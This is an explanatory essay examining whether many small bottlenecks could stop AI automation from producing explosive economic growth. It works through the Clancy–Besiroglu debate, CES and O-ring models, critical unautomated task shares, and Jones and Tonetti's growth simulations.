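# Can many small bottlenecks prevent explosive economic growth from automation?

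## The argument and where it comes from

The many-small-bottlenecks argument is that many minor obstacles, each too weak to matter much alone, could together prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from making the world economy grow many times faster than it does today. The economists who make this argument mostly expect AI to become very capable, and they expect growth to rise somewhat. The name echoes a phrase from *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu that the magazine *Asterisk* published in June 2023. Clancy predicted "a billion little bottlenecks" that would persistently slow the rate at which AI takes over human work.

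Clancy and Besiroglu wrote the exchange in a shared document over a few months, with Clancy as sceptic and Besiroglu as advocate, as Clancy recounts in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* They were considering AI far beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that spring, that could do most or all of the tasks people now do. Besiroglu thought such systems were about 80% likely to arrive this century and gave explosive growth a 65% chance if they did. Clancy gave it 10% to 20%, mostly for growth that would barely count as explosive. Besiroglu closed by offering 25% to 75% as a range that fairly balanced the conflicting evidence. The bottom of that range is only five points above Clancy's top figure, so they disagreed less than their opening estimates suggest.

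Explosive growth usually means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the normal rate. Davidson (2021) uses that threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use it too in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, where they require world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest earlier level (quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please). The debate used a slightly different test, which was at least ten times the past century's annual growth rate for at least a decade. Clancy applied this to income per person, which grew about 2% a year over the twentieth century, so 20% growth would meet the debate's test but not Davidson's. Ten years at 20% would equal about 90 years of ordinary growth and make people about six times richer. Ten years at 30% would multiply output almost fourteenfold, compared with an increase of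 about a third at 3%.

Three years later, economists still disagree. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found that published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

### Why AI might speed growth up at all

Growth theory offers a serious argument for explosive growth. Production needs labour, capital (machines and buildings) and ideas. Building a second factory and staffing it like the first doubles output without requiring new ideas, since any number of people can use the same idea, such as the chain rule in calculus. But twice as many people and machines also produce more new ideas, so output more than doubles. For most of history this created a feedback loop, because more output fed more people, who had more ideas. Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when people in richer countries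 began to have fewer children as output rose. Since then investment has been able to multiply machines but not workers, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year. AI that substitutes for labour would restore the loop, because investment could then multiply labour too, with firms buying more chips when they wanted more workers.

Clancy had worked through this case before the debate, in *What if we could automate invention?*, using a deliberately crude example. Suppose technology advances in steps, and each step takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the last. If the number of human inventors doubles every century, every step takes a century. If robots do the inventing instead, and each step makes the economy rich enough to build ten times as many of them, each step takes a fifth as long as the one before: a hundred years, then twenty,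 then four, then less than one. Clancy accepts this reasoning but is sceptical of its condition that robots do every part of inventing rather than most of it.

### Tasks, complements and the Baumol effect

Economists who study automation divide production into tasks, the separate pieces of work needed to make a product. A household's laundry, for example, involves two tasks, washing and folding. Suppose a load takes three hours to wash by hand and one hour to fold. A machine that washes ten times faster cuts the total from four hours to 78 minutes, so the household can do about three times as much laundry in a day. A machine that washes a hundred times faster raises that to 3.9 times. If washing took no time, the household could do four times as much but no more, because each load would still take an hour to fold. These gains depend on reallocation, since the person who used to wash must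 spend the freed hours folding.

Washing and folding laundry are complements, since an extra wash does not fold a shirt. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and for these two tasks it is close to 0. When σ is above 1, the plentiful task can largely replace the scarce one, but when it is below 1, the scarce task limits the result. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that in a whole economy with σ below 1, unlimited output of some tasks, but not all, still gives only finite total output. They call the scarce tasks "weak links"; other economists call them bottlenecks.

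Folding's share of the working time also rises, from a quarter at the start to 77% with the first machine and 97% with the second. This is the Baumol effect, which William Baumol described in the 1960s. Activities whose productivity grows slowly take up a rising share of costs and pull down overall growth. For example, televisions and food have become cheap while health care and education have become expensive, so rich countries spend a larger share of their money on health care and education.

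Michael Kremer gave the idea another form in 1993, partly inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, an O-ring, had gone brittle in the cold. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses a car as an example. Some of its parts could withstand 300 miles an hour, but the parts that could not limit its speed. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the same reasoning to research in a 2019 chapter on AI and growth. If discovery consists of many tasks and people must still do some of them, automating the rest does not by itself set off the loop. Clancy compares such research to a class project in which nobody may leave until the slowest student has finished.

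All of this predates the *Asterisk* debate. The earlier work did not establish whether the real economy contains enough slow tasks to matter, or what those tasks are.

### Clancy's list

Clancy answered in the debate with a long list of bottlenecks, which fall into seven kinds. Much work is physical, and good robots may not arrive along with good software. Some industries depend on scarce materials, which Clancy tentatively suggested might include rare earth metals. Others lack data, so a robot may have to learn an unwritten trade as slowly as a human apprentice does, because the trade doesn't generate examples any faster. Some production requires waiting, as crops take a season to grow no matter how clever the farmer is. Some customers want a human being, and people who have perfect recordings at home still go to concerts. Regulation delays many products. For example, a new medicine needs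 clinical trials before the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, will approve it. The last kind is zero-sum contests, such as two rival advertisers who each deploy more AI to win the same buyers.

The items grouped together as bottlenecks differ in kind. A legislature can repeal a licensing rule. Better AI does not help with concerts if audiences care whether the performer is a person. A bottleneck ordinarily means a task or input that output needs and that fails to speed up when the rest does. Advertising contests do not fit that meaning, since advertising might speed up a thousandfold. They are on the list because the rivals' efforts cancel out, so an economy that devotes more of its AI to them gets less benefit from it.

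Clancy thought that many bottlenecks together could stop explosive growth, though no single one could. "It's their accumulation," Clancy told Besiroglu, with materials holding back some sectors, time others, and data or regulation still others. A few sectors would face no bottleneck and might progress explosively, but their products would become cheap and make up a shrinking share of the economy unless people wanted vastly more of them. Software, for example, accounts for about 2% of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist, and making all of it free would boost output but produce nothing like unlimited growth.

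"Accumulation" can mean two things here. Clancy mostly means that different obstacles affect different parts of the economy. In a hypothetical case, seven obstacles that each held up a separate 4% of tasks would leave 28% of tasks unautomated, though none looked serious alone. The other meaning is that several obstacles affect the same tasks. If all seven did, only 4% of tasks would be held up, but those would be very hard to automate because all seven obstacles would have to be removed. Medicine looks like an example of this second kind. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* gives the example of a tenfold increase in good ideas for drugs, which leaves drug approval as the constraint. Even a faster regulator would still have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

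In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang cite the debate and reach a similar verdict. They lean towards the second meaning, in which obstacles are stacked on one task. They write that the hurdles are "stronger together than they are apart", and that clearing all of them is a "combinatorially harder problem" than clearing some. Their list overlaps with Clancy's and adds tacit knowledge, such as the know-how a master cook has but cannot write down. The two meanings call for different evidence. The effect of obstacles spread across the economy depends on the share of tasks they cover, which someone could in principle count, while the effect of obstacles stacked on one task depends on how long it takes to clear them all.

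### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, Clancy's case runs roughly like this:

1. Output depends on a very large number of tasks, and the tasks are complements.
2. In many of them something other than a shortage of intelligence sets the pace, such as a growing season, a licence or a customer's wish to deal with a person.
3. The obstacle differs from one part of the economy to another, so removing any single obstacle frees only a small part.
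4. Where nothing stands in the way, products become cheap and shrink as a share of spending, unless demand for them grows enormously.
5. The obstacles give way slowly and at different times, and new ones appear as old ones go.
6. Therefore growth rises, but does not reach ten times its past rate for a decade.

Besiroglu accepted that tasks complement one another but disagreed with Clancy over "many" and "slowly". Besiroglu replied that the existence of some bottleneck tasks proves little, and that a sceptic has to show that AI cannot do roughly 25% or more of all tasks. Clancy gave examples rather than a percentage, and added that the list must be incomplete because outsiders to an industry cannot see the details that slow it down. This claim about industries is plausible, but it leaves the second premise without a number.

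The fifth premise matters more than its place in the list suggests. Without it, the other premises allow a large burst of growth while machines take over the tasks they can do, followed by a slowdown when only the tasks that are hard to automate remain. The burst could easily last ten years. Besiroglu expected something like this, but he also expected the rewards for automating the last tasks to attract enough money and effort to automate them too.

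### Scope and pace

The bottleneck argument can be a claim about scope, that some tasks stay unautomated, or about pace, that machines eventually take over each task but later than enthusiasts expect. Clancy's wording shifts between the two. Bottlenecks that "slow the rate" of automation affect its pace, while a lasting preference for human performers limits its scope.

Clancy's earlier model of invention shows how the two fit together. Machines take over 2.3% of the remaining research tasks every year, so after a century people do only a tenth of the tasks they once did. The displaced researchers move to the remaining tasks. With population growing at 0.7% a year, each remaining task gains about 3% more people a year, and the economy climbs a step every 23 years instead of every hundred. This faster rate is constant whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%, because it depends on the pace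 of automation. Growth accelerates without limit only when machines do all the tasks. The result assumes that every task is essential. If researchers could replace most experiments with extra data analysis, partial automation would have effects much closer to those of full automation.

Clancy and Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth could happen in two ways, through very fast automation or complete automation, so a sceptic has to rule out both. If some tasks always require humans, automation can never be complete, but very fast automation could still cause explosive growth unless those tasks are numerous enough to keep the total gain small.

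Besiroglu thought that automation could raise output by a factor of ten to a hundred even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated. In the laundry example, where folding was a quarter of the work, the limit was a factor of four, so the larger increases require tasks that replace one another more easily than washing and folding do. Any such increase is a one-time rise in the level of output, and the growth rate it produces depends on how many years it takes. The table gives the average yearly growth when the rise is spread evenly over those years, leaving out growth from other sources.

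| Total rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 15% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 times | 26% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 100 times | 58% | 26% | 10% | 5% |

A fourfold rise within a decade is still less than 20% a year, the debate's test for explosive growth, so if tasks are as rigid as those in the laundry, a sceptic could win just by showing that machines can't do some of them. A hundredfold rise would pass the test if it took twenty years but not if it took fifty. This is why Besiroglu insisted that a sceptic must argue that automation will take something like a century, and why Clancy's claim about slow, staggered obstacles matters more to the dispute than any one task that machines might never do.

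The debaters also described the AI slightly differently. Besiroglu spoke of systems that do "most or all tasks" people perform, while Clancy's note to newsletter readers describes AI that can do any mental work. Besiroglu's wording largely rules out a shortage of capable robots, which is the main obstacle under Clancy's. This difference may explain some of the gap between the 65% and 10–20% estimates.

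### Preventing and delaying

Clancy asked whether annoying details would keep explosive growth "perpetually out of reach". Besiroglu had already answered that difficulty in replacing human labour would probably mean "delaying rather than blocking" such growth, and might even make the eventual jump larger. While a few tasks that are hard to automate hold output down, productivity in all the other tasks keeps rising, and when machines take over the last tasks, the economy gets the benefit of those gains all at once.

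Clancy sketched two ways in which obstacles that delay explosive growth could end up preventing it. In the first, people overcome the obstacles steadily but slowly. By the time they finish, the activities in which extra intelligence adds least (zero-sum contests, protected trades, and services that people value because a human provides them) have grown to make up much of the economy through the Baumol effect. In the second, every solution brings a new problem, so the number of obstacles never falls.

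More recent academic work makes weaker claims. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but argues that weak-link tasks delay the large gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. In a simulation they present as very preliminary, Jones and Tonetti compared two paths. On one, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in finite time. On the other, a small set of tasks stays human permanently, and long-run growth falls to the slow rate at which people themselves improve. Output per person is almost the same on both paths for the first 75 years. A later version of the paper revises some of the estimates and still finds a "remarkably slow" acceleration. If that is right, a forecast that stops at 2100 hardly depends on whether the bottlenecks last forever, and for most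 of this century nobody could tell from the growth figures which path the economy was on.

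## How small constraints add up in models of production

Two numbers mainly determine how much slow tasks hold back a fast economy. The unautomated share, f, is the fraction of tasks that machines cannot yet do cheaply. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists combine them in the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which gives total output from the work done on many separate tasks. They can use it to calculate how many small constraints would prevent explosive growth.

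### Averaging unequal tasks

Suppose a product needs two tasks equally, and one gets 1 unit of work while the other gets 100. If either task could fully replace the other, output would follow the plain average, 50.5. If the tasks were perfect complements, like left and right shoes, output would be 1, and the other 99 units of work would go to waste. The CES function covers the cases in between. It raises each amount to a power, averages the results, and then reverses the power:

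output = (average of inputᵨ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where inputᵨ means input^ρ

The power ρ, called the substitution parameter, is another way of expressing σ, since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the plain average. Negative values pull the result towards the scarcer task. With σ = ½, for example, ρ is −1, so the formula averages 1/1 and 1/100 to get 0.505, then takes the reciprocal to get an output of 1.98. With σ = ⅓, ρ is −2 and output is only 1.41.

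At σ = ½, raising the plentiful task from 100 units to infinity lowers its term in the average from 0.01 to zero, which increases output only from 1.98 to 2. So when tasks are strong complements, it makes little difference whether a machine does its task very cheaply or for free.

### The gain when most tasks become free

Erdil and Besiroglu apply this function to a whole economy in one of their three arguments for explosive growth. The argument relies on a level effect, a one-time rise in output, which would have to be large and quick. They present it as a worst case, in which people still do essential work, and are less confident in it than in their other two arguments, which are based on faster research and a growing stock of digital workers.

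An example with 100 tasks illustrates their result. Each task gets one unit of work, so output is 1. Machines then take over 75 of the tasks at almost no cost, which leaves f at 25%. With ρ = −2, each task contributes 1 divided by the square of its input. The automated tasks have unlimited input and contribute nothing, while the other 25 contribute 1 each. The average over all 100 is 0.25, and raising that to the power −½ gives 2. Output only doubles, even though three-quarters of the tasks are automated. For any f and ρ, the gain is f^(1/ρ).

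That calculation assumes that everyone who did the 75 automated tasks is now idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks, 100 units of work are spread over 25 tasks, four units each. Each of these tasks now contributes 1/16, the average falls to 1/64, and output is 8. Reallocation multiplies the earlier gain by 1/f, so the formula becomes f^((1−ρ)/ρ), or (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). For perfect complements, σ is 0 and the gain is 1/f, which is the factor of four in the laundry example, where folding made up a quarter of the work.

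The table shows the factor by which output would increase with full reallocation. Erdil and Besiroglu published the columns for ρ = −0.2, −0.4 and −2, and the other two follow from their formula.

| Unautomated share f | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | σ = ½ (ρ = −1) | σ = ⅓ (ρ = −2) | Perfect complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million | 36,000 | 400 | 89 | 20 |
| 10% | 1 million | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
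| 25% | 4,100 | 128 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

Erdil and Besiroglu call f = 25% and σ = ⅓ pessimistic, but draw two different conclusions from these values. When discussing customers who prefer human service, they write that the eightfold rise would suffice for explosive growth if it took less than a decade. When discussing unreliable AI that needs human supervisors, they write that the same values could quite plausibly block explosive growth. The difference depends on a couple of years, since an eightfold rise averages 30% a year if it takes just under eight years and 23% if it takes ten.

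In the *Asterisk* debate, Besiroglu claimed that output could rise ten to a hundred times with a quarter of tasks unautomated. Under the formula, a tenfold rise requires σ of about 0.4, and a hundredfold rise about 0.7. Some published estimates of σ are below that range and others are above it.

### How many constraints it takes

Ten years of 30% annual growth multiply output by 13.8. Setting the gain equal to 13.8 and solving for f gives a critical unautomated share of 13.8^−(1−σ), which is about 17% at σ = ⅓. If a larger share of tasks stays unautomated, growth over a ten-year transition will average less than 30% a year.

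Now suppose each constraint holds up 0.5% of all tasks. This share is small but not trivial, about a quarter of software's share of the American economy. The table gives the number of constraints needed to reach the critical share, first if no two affect the same task, and then if each affects a random 0.5% of tasks, so some constraints overlap. The last column gives the critical share if displaced workers stay idle.

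| σ (ρ) | Critical share | Constraints, no overlap | Constraints, random overlap | Critical share without reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements | 7% | 15 | 16 | any share at all |
| ⅓ (−2) | 17% | 35 | 39 | 0.5% |
| ½ (−1) | 27% | 54 | 63 | 7% |
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 47% | 95 | 128 | 35% |

Clancy's claim that many obstacles could together prevent explosive growth, even if none could alone, therefore holds arithmetically. At σ = ⅓, with reallocation, a single constraint of this size would still allow output to rise about 2,800-fold. Ten would allow an 89-fold rise, twenty a 32-fold rise and thirty-five slightly less than the 13.8-fold rise that explosive growth requires. Growth falls only gradually beyond that threshold. The thirty-sixth constraint lowers average annual growth over the decade from 29.9% to 29.3%, and fifty constraints still leave it at 23%, far above any rate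 the world economy has achieved.

These figures also depend on how long the transition takes. At σ = ⅓, the critical share is 42% if the transition takes five years and 3% if it takes twenty. The figures leave out growth from other sources. If ordinary growth of 3% a year continued during the ten years, automation would have to multiply output by only 10.3, and the critical share would rise from 17% to 21%.

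### Overlap and concentration

Random overlap makes little difference when each constraint is small, but real constraints tend to cluster, as they do in medicine. If every constraint fell within the same fifth of the economy, it would take about 80 of them, rather than 35, to reach the critical share at σ = ⅓. At σ = ½ no number would be enough, because the critical share is 27% and the constraints could hold up at most 20% of tasks.

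A long list of obstacles is thus weak evidence that f is large. At σ = ⅓, four constraints that each held up a separate 5% of tasks would limit the rise in output to 11 times, while thirty that each held up a separate 0.5% would allow 17 times. Clancy's "billion little bottlenecks" would reach the critical share if each held up less than a billionth of all tasks and none overlapped, but would fall well short if they all concerned the approval of new drugs. A sceptic needs to estimate the total share of tasks that at least one obstacle holds up.

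How those tasks are spread across industries also matters if tasks within an industry are stricter complements than the products of different industries. Suppose there are ten industries of equal size, tasks within each are perfect complements, and σ across industries is ½. If people must still do a tenth of the tasks in every industry, output can rise tenfold in each industry and therefore in the whole economy. If people must instead do all the tasks in one industry and none in the other nine, everyone can move into that industry, and total output rises a hundredfold. The unautomated share is 10% in both cases, but the bottlenecks prevent ten years of explosive growth only when they are spread across industries. This favours Clancy's argument, because the obstacles it describes occur in nearly every part of the economy.

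### Infinite software

The same function can make AI look almost unimportant. At Stanford in May 2026, Jones said that infinite software would make the United States "just 2% richer". The figure equals software's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

Jones and Tonetti derive the result from the share of GDP, s, that goes to the tasks that become free. The gain is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Replacing 1 − s with f gives f^(1/ρ), Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for an economy without reallocation. So the two sides agree on the mathematics. Jones gets a tiny gain because he frees 2% of the economy, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu get enormous gains because they free 75% to 95%. Jones and Tonetti note that shares of GDP are more practical to use because the fraction of tasks is hard to observe, unlike spending.

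The 2% figure holds only at σ = ½. It falls to 0.9% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and rises to 6% at σ = ¾. They also consider machines doing half of all paid work, roughly the cognitive half, with infinite productivity. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, so this work accounts for about a third of GDP, and the formula gives a gain of 19% at σ = 0.3. Conversable Economist quotes the same 19% for AI that replaces half of all inputs, but replacing inputs worth half of GDP would give 35% at that σ.

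Both calculations assume that workers stay in their current tasks. If workers replaced by machines moved to the remaining tasks, freeing a third of the economy would raise output by 78% instead of 19%. The gap widens as automation spreads. Jones suggests in one of his slides that making 17 links of a 20-link chain infinitely strong "can have modest effects". In that example, with σ = 0.3, output would rise to 2.3 times its original level without reallocation and to 15 times with it, the latter just enough for ten years of explosive growth. Letting workers move would raise output more than increasing σ from 0.3 to ½.

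Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in the full version of their model, which simulates growth over time. Growth accelerates slowly in this version because σ is low and machines take over tasks gradually. Bayesian Investor disputes that pace in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expecting earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30% by 2040. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% by then.

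Some displaced workers could probably take up the remaining work, but not all of them, since a redundant programmer may not make a good nurse. If half could, the critical share at σ = ⅓ would be 12%, or 24 constraints of 0.5% each rather than 35. If none could, two such constraints would be enough.

### Adding, multiplying and waiting

Economists have other rules for combining many small changes, and some of them treat bottlenecks very differently.

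Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, gives the effect of productivity gains on total output. It multiplies each producer's gain by that producer's sales as a share of GDP and adds the results. A 1% improvement in an industry with sales of 4% of GDP raises output by 0.04%. The theorem is convenient because it doesn't require knowing σ or who can change jobs, but it is exact only for small changes and would predict infinite output if applied to an infinite increase in software.

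Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, showed how Hulten's theorem goes wrong when changes are large. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, so the theorem implies that equal setbacks to the two would do equal harm. But a large setback to electricity would do more harm, because most factories have no substitute for it, while shoppers can go to another store. When industries are complements, large setbacks do more harm than the theorem implies, and large improvements do less good. Allowing for this nearly tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks, from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

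Baqaee and Farhi also studied a simple economy in which industries buy nothing from one another. If some of the industries become infinitely productive, their equations reduce to the same two formulas as above, one for workers who stay in their industry and one for workers who move. For the United States, they estimated that the rising weight of slow-growing industries took 20 percentage points off the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) between 1948 and 2014. TFP growth is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. The loss is about 0.3 points a year, so bottlenecks have slowed growth noticeably but have not come close to stopping it.

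Kremer's O-ring model multiplies the probabilities that each task goes right, because one failure can ruin the product. If a product needs 100 tasks and each succeeds 99% of the time, only 37% of the products work, so 1% failure rates together destroy almost two-thirds of output. But the last few flaws are not especially important in this model. If AI perfected 90 of the tasks, 90% of the products would work, and perfecting the other ten would raise output by only 11%. Under the CES function with σ below 1, by contrast, the last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains. Conversable Economist's example of a car whose weakest parts set its top speed fits perfect complements better than it fits Kremer's model.

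Amdahl's law applies to steps done in sequence. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967 to show how much speeding up part of a program speeds up the whole. If a fraction f of the original time cannot be reduced and the rest of the work runs m times faster, the whole job runs 1/(f + (1 − f)/m) times faster. The laundry example was a case of this law with f equal to a quarter. As m grows, the overall speedup approaches 1/f, the same limit as for perfect complements with full reallocation.

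The law limits how soon one job finishes, not how many jobs can run at once. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. If the laboratory work became instant, the drug would still take six years. But firms could test five times as many drugs at once if they found enough patients and doctors. The length of the trials delays the gains, while a shortage of patients would limit their size.

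Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that the order of steps can matter as well as their number. In their model, a firm can give AI a run of neighbouring steps, called a chain, and the gains depend on how closely the steps that AI can do cluster together. A firm can gain by giving AI a step that people do better, if that step sits inside a chain. A small, isolated human advantage may therefore be less of a bottleneck than a count of tasks suggests. A legal requirement that a person perform the step would still constrain the firm, because it could not choose to give that step to AI.

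### Assumptions that favour each side

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the very large gains in their table depend on machines that supply unlimited work on every automated task. They give the example that if AI added at most nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They also estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

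How much this matters depends on σ. Suppose machines supply 100 times the old amount of work on each automated task, and f is 10%. At σ = ⅓ the gain is 30-fold, close to the 32-fold gain with unlimited machine work. At σ = 0.71 the gain is 70-fold, compared with 3,200-fold with unlimited machine work. The critical share at σ = 0.71 also falls, from 47% to 37%. Some of the most dramatic predictions are therefore the least reliable, because they come from values of σ at which the amount of machine work still matters a great deal. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a related limit. If replacing the people in an essential physical task would take more computing power than the world will ever have, people will keep doing some of it.

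Assuming full reallocation also favours explosive growth, and the assumption fits some of Clancy's obstacles much better than others. If customers want human carers or musicians, displaced workers can supply more of both, but extra workers cannot make wheat ripen sooner or create more of a scarce metal. For physical limits like these, the formula without reallocation is more accurate, and at σ = ⅓ it gives a critical share of just 0.5%. A sceptic would have a much stronger case by identifying even a few essential inputs that neither workers nor machines can increase than by listing many jobs that people must do.

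Other assumptions favour the sceptics. The formulas assume that unautomated tasks do not improve, apart from having more people work on them. But AI might help a clinical trial recruit patients faster without replacing the doctors who run it. If every unautomated task became twice as productive over the decade, about 7% a year, the total gain would double. With f = 25% and σ = ⅓, output would rise 16-fold rather than 8-fold, which is enough for explosive growth. The critical share would rise from 17% to 28%.

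The formulas also hold everything else constant, although a richer economy can build more machines and pay for more research. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* accounts for this feedback by using a simulation model that Davidson published in 2023, with a permanent ceiling on automation. When machines can never do more than 80% of tasks, annual growth peaks at 44% and stays above 10% for about 14 years. With a ceiling of 60%, the peak is 23%, and with a ceiling of 40%, it is 12%. Growth of 30% therefore becomes unreachable somewhere between f = 20% and f = 40%. This is close to the middle of the range from the simpler formula, although the simulation's peaks are for a single year and the formula gives a ten-year average.

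Using one σ for the whole economy could overstate or understate how much bottlenecks limit growth. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries tend to be complements while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. If a licensing dispute stops one airline from automating, passengers can switch to another, so the dispute hardly matters. But switching doesn't help if a rule stops every airline from automating. A constraint therefore counts as a bottleneck only if it holds up an activity for everyone who performs it.

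The list of tasks is also fixed. New products don't necessarily get round old bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti point out that adding an essential task to a set of complements can lower output, because it adds another weak link. They avoid this problem by treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling the soil with a tractor steered by satellite. Small constraints would matter less in a model where people could drop a slow task and meet the same need another way.

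## Whether bottlenecks last once there is a reward for removing them

The formulas for a one-time rise in output hold the unautomated share f fixed, but f falls over time, and how fast it falls depends partly on how much people gain by automating the remaining tasks. A sceptic therefore has to show both that many tasks are slow and that they will stay slow as the reward for speeding them up grows.

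### Why growth would come late

Suppose tasks are perfect complements, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year. If f is the share of tasks people still do, output is proportional to 1/f and grows at a rate of 0.01/f a year. Growth is 2%, about the historical rate, when f is 50%. It reaches 10% when f is 10%, and 30% only when f is near 3%. If tasks are less rigid complements, growth is multiplied by 1/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

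| Unautomated share f | Years since f was 50% | Output (perfect complements) | Growth (perfect complements) | Growth (σ = 0.3) | Growth (σ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 25% | 25 | 2 | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| 10% | 40 | 5 | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| 5% | 45 | 10 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 3% | 47 | 17 | 33% | 48% | 67% |

Automation proceeds at the same pace in every row. With perfect complements, output only doubles in the first 25 years but more than triples in the last seven. Decades of ordinary growth are therefore weak evidence against a later surge.

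If some tasks could never be automated, growth from automation would end before its fastest phase. If machines could never do the last 5% of tasks, growth would approach 20% just before they reached that limit, and then this source of growth would stop. Output would triple over the final ten years, an average of 12% a year. For growth to average 30% over ten years, f, the share of tasks machines can never do, would have to be below 0.8% with perfect complements, or below 2% at σ = 0.3. The critical share for perfect complements was 7% in the earlier calculation because machines there took over 93% of tasks within ten years, while here they take over only 10% in that time.

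The surge also depends on machines taking over the same number of percentage points of tasks each year. If they take over a constant percentage of the *remaining* tasks, growth never accelerates. With perfect complements, automating 1.7% of the remainder each year keeps growth at 1.7%. The estimates that Jones and Tonetti use in their simulations fit this second pattern better. In those estimates, people did 67% of tasks in 1950, 45% in 1975, 28% in 2000 and 19% in 2023. The remainder shrank by 1.6% to 1.9% a year throughout, while the number of percentage points automated each year fell by half. The share of tasks done by people would fall from 19% to 3% in 16 years at one percentage point a year, but in about 109 years at 1.7% of the remainder a year.

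### When machines do the research

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the same reasoning to the production of ideas. In a standard model of research, the flow of new ideas equals research effort multiplied by the existing stock of ideas raised to the power φ. A negative φ means ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti use φ = −2. With that value, each time the stock doubles, researchers need eight times the effort to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. The stock of ideas then grows a third as fast as research effort.

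If research tasks are perfect complements, effective research effort is the number of researchers per remaining human task. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, effort grows by 3% a year and ideas by 1%. If machines take over 4% instead, effort grows by 5% and ideas by 1.7%. As in Clancy's earlier model of invention, growth is higher but still steady until machines do every research task.

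Clancy argued in the debate that partial automation of this kind resembles the twentieth century. In Clancy's sketch, each research task takes 1% more hours every year because innovation gets harder. Machines also take over 1% of tasks each year, and the people they displace retrain for the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1% more workers. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. They cancel out only if machines take over 1% of the tasks still left to people each year. If machines instead took over one percentage point of all tasks each year, they would free a growing fraction of the remaining researchers, and progress would accelerate as in the table.

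Aghion, Jones and Jones take the pace of automation as given, so no reward for removing bottlenecks can change it in their model. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) interprets their result to mean that growth stays limited by the sectors that are hardest to improve, even though full automation could in principle make it explosive.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the pace of automation responds to the economy. Either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms switch to the machine once it is cheaper. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, which makes machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. The model also includes one reward for removing bottlenecks, because rising wages give firms a reason to automate tasks that were not worth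 automating before.

Jones and Tonetti ran their model with two sets of numbers. In the cautious version, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, when machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Both versions assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose "via introspection".

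According to the March 2026 paper, growth in the cautious version reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the fast version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Income can't actually become infinite, but this result means that nothing in the equations stops growth from accelerating.

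The fast version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year. Actual growth has been far lower, so the version's dates are already too early. The more useful result is that the explosion takes about 40 years from when all machines start improving as computers have.

The earlier finding that output hardly changes for 75 years if some tasks always need humans holds only in the cautious version. In the fast version, those tasks make an enormous difference to output within 40 years.

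#### How close the cautious version is to exploding

One number, Φ, measures the strength of the loop from ideas to automation and back. If total output rises by 1%, research spending rises by 1%, and the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise output per person by Φ%. When Φ is above 1, each round of the loop is larger than the one before, and growth explodes. When Φ is below 1, the rounds shrink and growth settles at

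long-run growth = Φn/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. The cautious version has Φ = 0.95 and n = 1%, which gives 19% a year. This almost meets the debate's test for explosive growth, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that hardly any of the acceleration comes this century. The fast version has Φ = 2.06.

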